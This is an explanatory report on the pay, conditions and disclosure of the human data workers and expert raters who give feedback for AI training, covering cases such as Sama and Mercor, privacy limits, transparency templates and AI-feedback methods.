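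In 2023 Senator Edward Markey and other US lawmakers wrote to AI companies about data workers' conditions. Lawmakers can embarrass a company into answering such a letter, but they can't use it to set wages. A UCLA Anderson Review article on the mistreatment of these workers noted that the concern had not yet changed any law or regulation.

### What happened after the publicity

The clearest benefits followed an earlier TIME story, from February 2022, about Sama employees who moderated content for Facebook. Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* credits it with leading to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to unionize. The lawsuit and the vote gave workers ways to fight for better terms but did not themselves raise pay.

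The same story may have cost other workers their income. Three days after it appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down its work for OpenAI. Four employees told Perrigo that managers had given the Facebook story as a reason. Sama said instead that OpenAI had asked it to collect images in illegal categories, and that it canceled everything once its East Africa team raised concerns. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Both reasons could have played a part.

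Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months earlier than planned. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. The cancellation spared them more disturbing material, but one recalled that they had told managers "it was a way to provide for our families." In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi.

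All this happened before the article about OpenAI came out on January 18, 2023. The OpenAI contract had ended ten months earlier, so the article could not have caused its loss, as people sometimes assume, or improved its terms.

One of Sama's customers, a subsidiary of Lufthansa, responded to the Facebook story by asking Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, and later stopped doing business with Sama. This suggests that embarrassment alone may not make companies improve conditions, since a customer that can leave quietly may find that easier than paying for better wages.

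Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, later stopped offering work in Kenya. This ended complaints about its current pay there but didn't raise anyone's wages. Vendors also leave countries for reasons unrelated to publicity, such as costs and changing client needs, so a departure is weak evidence about the effects of publicity unless the reasons are known.

Many workers want to keep this work, so a vendor doesn't help them by closing a project. In the US survey, workers valued remote jobs with flexible hours, and 34% reported a disability. Some couldn't do a conventional job because of illness or caring duties. One Telus worker said the job "could be perfect" if the company fixed some of its problems.

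These cases are still a poor test of general disclosure. An exposé usually names one vendor and one or two clients, and the clients can switch to a vendor that nobody has written about. If every lab had to publish the same facts about every major vendor, labs would find it harder to avoid scrutiny by switching, and a lab that paid well could show it. Labs might still stop hiring in the countries where conditions looked worst, including those where workers most needed the money. No large group of labs has yet published pay and conditions in a form that can be compared over time, so we don't know which effect would be larger.

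### Publishing facts and enforcing standards

Disclosure would not by itself make low pay illegal. US employees have a right to the minimum wage, but independent contractors don't, and about a fifth of the workers in the US survey were contractors. If a lab's vendor paid contractors $5 an hour once unpaid waiting time was counted, disclosing the figure might embarrass the lab, but it would not entitle the contractors to back pay.

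Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute, scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. It gives a point only when it has evidence that the platform meets the standard. A company that published very low wages could earn the Transparency Index's labor point, but not Fairwork's points for pay. Fairwork's scores give platforms a target, although a platform can ignore a bad score.

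Labs can also write standards into their contracts with vendors, as Anthropic does for worker wellbeing. Workers would benefit more from a contract term they could invoke, with a way to complain directly to the lab, than from the lab publishing the same policy.

Data protection law shows how disclosure and enforcement can work together. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can demand the personal data a company holds about them, and regulators can fine a company that refuses. Content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria had an immediate use for their employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements, which their employers had never given them, and they have used this law to get copies. The complaints against Scale will test whether the same right works for people who rank chatbot answers.

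Enforceable standards can also lead to job losses. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for Telus in Missouri, earned $14 an hour when the state's minimum wage was $13.75 and about to rise to $15. Gill told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he expected Telus to let him go rather than pay the new rate. Buyers can respond to a minimum wage in one state, or an exposé about one vendor, by moving the work elsewhere.

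## Why do companies withhold these details, and what could they disclose instead?

Labs seldom explain why they publish so little about feedback workers. Anthropic said further details were proprietary in its response to the Transparency Index. Labs could also cite security, privacy and the role of vendors, and these arguments deserve an answer even if no lab has formally made them.

### Trade secrets

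A lab may spend years working out what its raters should reward, which mistakes matter most and how to settle hard cases. A rival that obtained the resulting instructions could copy much of the method without paying for the experiments behind them.

In March 2026, hackers breached Mercor, a vendor that serves several competing labs. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the hackers may have taken labeling protocols, criteria for selecting data and details of training strategies. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Meta didn't publicly explain the pause, but it fits the view that these methods are valuable.

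That is a good reason to withhold detailed instructions but a weak reason to withhold pay, because recruiters advertise it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements that any rival can read. A lab might reasonably keep the price it pays a vendor confidential, but it can publish workers' wages without revealing that price.

The trade-secret argument is therefore a stronger objection to the disclosures alignment researchers want than to those labor researchers want. Even so, a lab could say whether it screened raters for agreement with its staff, and how often raters and staff agreed, without publishing the instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such details in 2022.

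### Security

A public list of vendors would show someone who wanted to corrupt a model where to apply as a rater, or someone who wanted a lab's methods which vendor to attack.

The Mercor breach shows that vendors are worth attacking, but also that hiding their names offers little protection. The hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that millions of developers use. The bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. An attack like that doesn't require a list of Mercor's clients. Journalists have also named those clients. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) adds Google.

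An infiltrator would gain more from knowing which project supplies data for which model, and when, than from knowing a lab's vendors. A lab can name its vendors once a year without revealing those details. Neither alignment researchers nor labor researchers need the names of individual raters.

### Privacy in small groups

Suppose a lab has 40 raters and publishes a table that divides them by five countries, four age bands and two genders. The table has 40 cells, so each holds one person on average. If it also shows pay or political views, anyone who knows that a neighbor works for the lab may be able to look up that neighbor's pay or views.

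Averages can also reveal details about individuals. Suppose a company reports that its ten raters earn an average of $20 an hour, then reports an average of $21 after an eleventh joins. If nobody else's pay has changed, the newcomer must earn 11 × $21 − 10 × $20 = $31 an hour.

These are real risks, but statistical offices routinely deal with them. A lab can publish each characteristic separately, combine any group of fewer than ten people with another group, and round its figures. The risks are lower for large vendors, since totals for thousands of people identify nobody. Rare specialists are the exception, because a vendor might have only three pediatric heart surgeons, and a line about them would reveal almost as much as their names.

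### Facts that only the vendor holds

A lab that buys from several vendors, some of which use staffing firms, may not know what the workers earn. If it repeats a vendor's incorrect figures, it misleads the public. OpenAI said that its vendor Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care, but it was responding to criticism, not explaining why it withheld information. A lab's lawyers might also worry that monitoring wages would make the lab look like the workers' employer.

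But the lab writes, or at least negotiates, the contract. If Anthropic can require vendors to meet wellbeing standards, it can also require them to report median pay, unpaid hours and the countries where people work. The lab could label the figures as the vendor's own and check a sample by asking workers directly. The legal worry is harder to dismiss because the answer depends on each country's employment law, but it is more a reason to draft disclosures carefully than to withhold them.

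### Partial disclosure

A lab doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| What the lab discloses | What outsiders learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the whole workforce | How many raters there are, their countries, ages and expertise | Whether a few people made most of the judgments, and conditions at any one vendor |
| Pay ranges by country | The lowest and highest hourly rates | How many people earn each rate, and how much of their time is unpaid |
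| Vendors' names and contract standards | Whom to question, and what the vendor has promised | Whether the vendor keeps its promises |
| Full records, privately, to an auditor | The auditor's conclusions | The evidence behind them, and anything the auditor didn't check |

Pay ranges are the easiest of these to misread. If 95 raters earn $20 an hour and five lawyers earn $400, the range is $20 to $400 and the average is $39, although almost everyone earns $20. The median and the pay of the lowest-earning tenth would be much more informative.

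Casper and colleagues propose that labs disclose sensitive details privately, because they worry that publishing some technical details could help people build AI systems for misuse. They expect that labs can often describe their safety measures without revealing such details, and where they can't, they can show the details to auditors instead. This would work well for many of the questions alignment researchers ask. For example, an auditor with the full records could check whether a lab removed raters who disagreed with its staff, and report the answer without publishing the instructions.

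It works less well for labor. Someone deciding whether to accept a job can't use a confidential report, and neither can a journalist or a union. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favor disclosure behind closed doors, which cannot create public trust by itself. (Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups.)

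Companies could also disclose information privately to workers. Partnership on AI's *Improving Labor Transparency in AI through Worker Inclusion* takes as its model union bargaining, during which workers can ask their employer for information. Freelancers on a platform usually have no union to bargain for them, so they would need a contractual right to information.

For some tasks, workers need the information before they start. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks involving disturbing content. Many saw a trade-off between warning workers about the content and getting good data. The concern may be sincere, but it is a poor reason to withhold a warning, because people can't agree to see material they haven't been told about.

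### Forms that labs could already use

Researchers have designed several forms for documenting datasets, which differ in what they cover about workers. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed recording annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and training. These details would help someone judge whose views a dataset contains, but they don't include pay. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, includes a question about who collected the data and how much they were paid. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Mark Díaz and colleagues, comes closest to serving both alignment and labor researchers. It covers how developers chose annotators, which platform they used, what they paid and how they handled disagreement.

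Qian and colleagues report that few universities or companies have adopted such forms, partly because nobody holds them accountable for doing so. They also criticize CrowdWorkSheets for treating disclosure as a matter for designers to reflect on rather than a duty tied to workers' well-being.

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, have the best evidence on whether it helps to ask for the facts. They examined papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from AI journals published by Springer, all of which used crowdworkers. They compared these with psychology papers and with papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

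| Papers using crowdworkers | Number | Reported pay | Reported demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–22 | 128 | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–21 | 143 | 24% | 9% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–21 | 275 | 22% | 25% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 74% | 62% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 65% | 90% |

The comparison isn't quite fair to AI researchers, who mostly pay people to evaluate a model's output. Psychologists usually study the crowdworkers themselves, so the workers' backgrounds are part of the result. Hawkins and Mittelstadt therefore looked separately at papers that studied people's behavior. The gap was smaller, but only 45% of such papers at NeurIPS reported demographics, compared with 94% in psychology. The NeurIPS figure is based on just 22 papers.

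In 2021 the NeurIPS organizers introduced a checklist with a question about hourly pay, and the share of crowdwork papers that reported pay rose from 12% to 54% in a year. The checklist had no question about demographics, and the share that reported them stayed at about one in ten. Researchers evidently report more when someone who controls publication asks a specific question. But no one has equivalent control over a lab's system card, and a lab can release a model without submitting a paper to anyone.

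### Partnership on AI's guidelines

Partnership on AI has written guidelines for companies that buy data work. The five guidelines tell companies to:

- pay workers at least a local living wage;
- run a pilot before the main project;
- choose workers with suitable skills;
- test the instructions and training materials;
- give workers a way to ask questions and contest rejected work.

Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, a draft for public comment, asks companies about these details. Several of its questions match complaints that workers have made. For example, it asks whether pay covers the time spent finding tasks and reading instructions, and whether a suspended worker can appeal. It also asks which countries workers come from, what share work through platforms, what support they get with traumatic material, and what data the company collects about them.

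A company could answer nearly all of these questions without stating a wage. The questions about pay cover policies and how teams calculate rates, so "we pay above the living wage" would be a plausible reply. The most detailed answers might also stay inside the company, since Partnership on AI recommends that each development team report to a central team, and only the company-level questions are meant for broader reporting.

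Google DeepMind is the best-documented adopter of the guidelines. In 2022 it and Partnership on AI published a case study of how it had put them into practice. The study was useful to other companies, but it described internal procedures, not what the workers behind any particular model earned. Partnership on AI also praised OpenAI for discussing its data workers in the 2023 GPT-4 system card. There, OpenAI promised annotators a market wage and the right to refuse unpleasant tasks, but did not say how much the wage was.

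Adoption of the guidelines has therefore produced some accounts of policy, but little that outsiders could use to compare working conditions. In its 2026 review of 13 organizations and more than 150 documents, Partnership on AI found that model providers had published no research on the risks of worker abuse or on labor sourcing. The review mainly covered the effects of models after release, so it does not directly test the guidelines. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found a similar pattern more widely, with companies increasingly adopting guidelines on responsible AI but struggling to fit them into daily work.

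### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, covers public and licensed datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. It has no questions about the pay, location or working conditions of the people who wrote or labeled that data.

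Developers must also keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, where their data came from and how they curated it. Regulators can request this documentation, but it is not public.

### Does the move to expert raters settle the matter?

Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing now recruit professionals, including lawyers and doctors, as raters. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 an hour or more, *Humans in the machine* (Bianet, 2026) mentions $150 or more, and the attorneys' advertisements reached $400. These rates may make low pay seem like a problem of the past.

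Josh Dzieza explained the change in a feature for The Verge, which also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). A model can learn programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs, but the quality of a financial analysis is harder for a computer to check. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain.

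One of them, a former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya, lost her work in content marketing to AI. She clicked on an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour, but found it suspicious and closed the page. A few weeks later, still out of work, she accepted an invitation to apply to Mercor. To take the job, she had to install monitoring software. Her managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started and was canceled a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed.

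It is hard to estimate income from even a high hourly rate when the hours are so uncertain. Someone who gets two eight-hour days in a month at $45 an hour earns $720. A screenwriter quoted in Longreads' summary of Dzieza's feature called the work "the gig economy to the very extreme." For expert raters, a useful disclosure would include how many hours people typically get and how often projects end early.

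Contractors have also raised disputes over pay and privacy. In late 2025, contractors on a Mercor project called Musen complained of a pay cut and lost hours, according to VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. The 2026 breach may have exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers, and Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor faced at least seven class actions afterward. The experts' rates also don't apply to everyone else. The US data workers surveyed in 2025 had a median wage of $15 an hour, and the rates advertised to lawyers don't show that this median has risen.

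For alignment researchers, the change makes expertise more important and probably makes nationality less so, at least for factual questions. But a rubric can contain value judgments. Suppose a doctor writes one for medical advice that gives five points for the correct dose, three for a warning about side effects and two for plain language. An answer with the correct dose and the warning scores 8, and one with the correct dose and plain language scores 7. If the doctor had given plain language four points, the second answer would have won by 9 to 8. The doctor's choice affects every answer scored with the rubric, while an ordinary rater's choice affects one comparison among thousands.

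### What AI feedback leaves to people

AI feedback might also seem to make the question obsolete, since a model can compare answers faster and more cheaply than people can. It usually works like this:

1. People write principles, such as "prefer the answer that is less likely to help someone commit a crime".
2. The model in training writes two answers to the same prompt.
3. A judge model reads the prompt, the answers and a principle, and estimates which answer fits the principle better. It might give A an 80% chance of being the better one.
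4. The lab trains a reward model on these estimates, just as it would on human choices. An 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.
5. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a well-known method that used AI judgments to make the model less harmful but still used human judgments to make it helpful. Labs can also have an AI model score responses using an expert's rubric.

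Human work is still part of the business. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Mercor also says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries, although it isn't clear whether salaries include contractors' pay. Investors, at least, expect labs to keep paying for human expertise alongside AI judgments.

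A lab that uses AI feedback has fewer people to describe, but each may have more influence. It could start by disclosing who wrote the principles, who could veto them, and whether it consulted anyone outside the company. Publishing the principles helps but doesn't provide this information.

People also have to check the judge model, usually by comparing its choices with those of human raters. If a lab reports that the two agree 90% of the time, the figure means little unless the lab also says who the raters were. In the earlier example, group X preferred answer A and group Y preferred answer B. A judge that always chose A would look fairly accurate if the lab checked it only against group X.

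If an AI judge was trained with RLHF, its judgments partly reflect the choices of earlier feedback workers, and those choices then influence each model it judges. A lab that uses another company's model as a judge may not know who those workers were.
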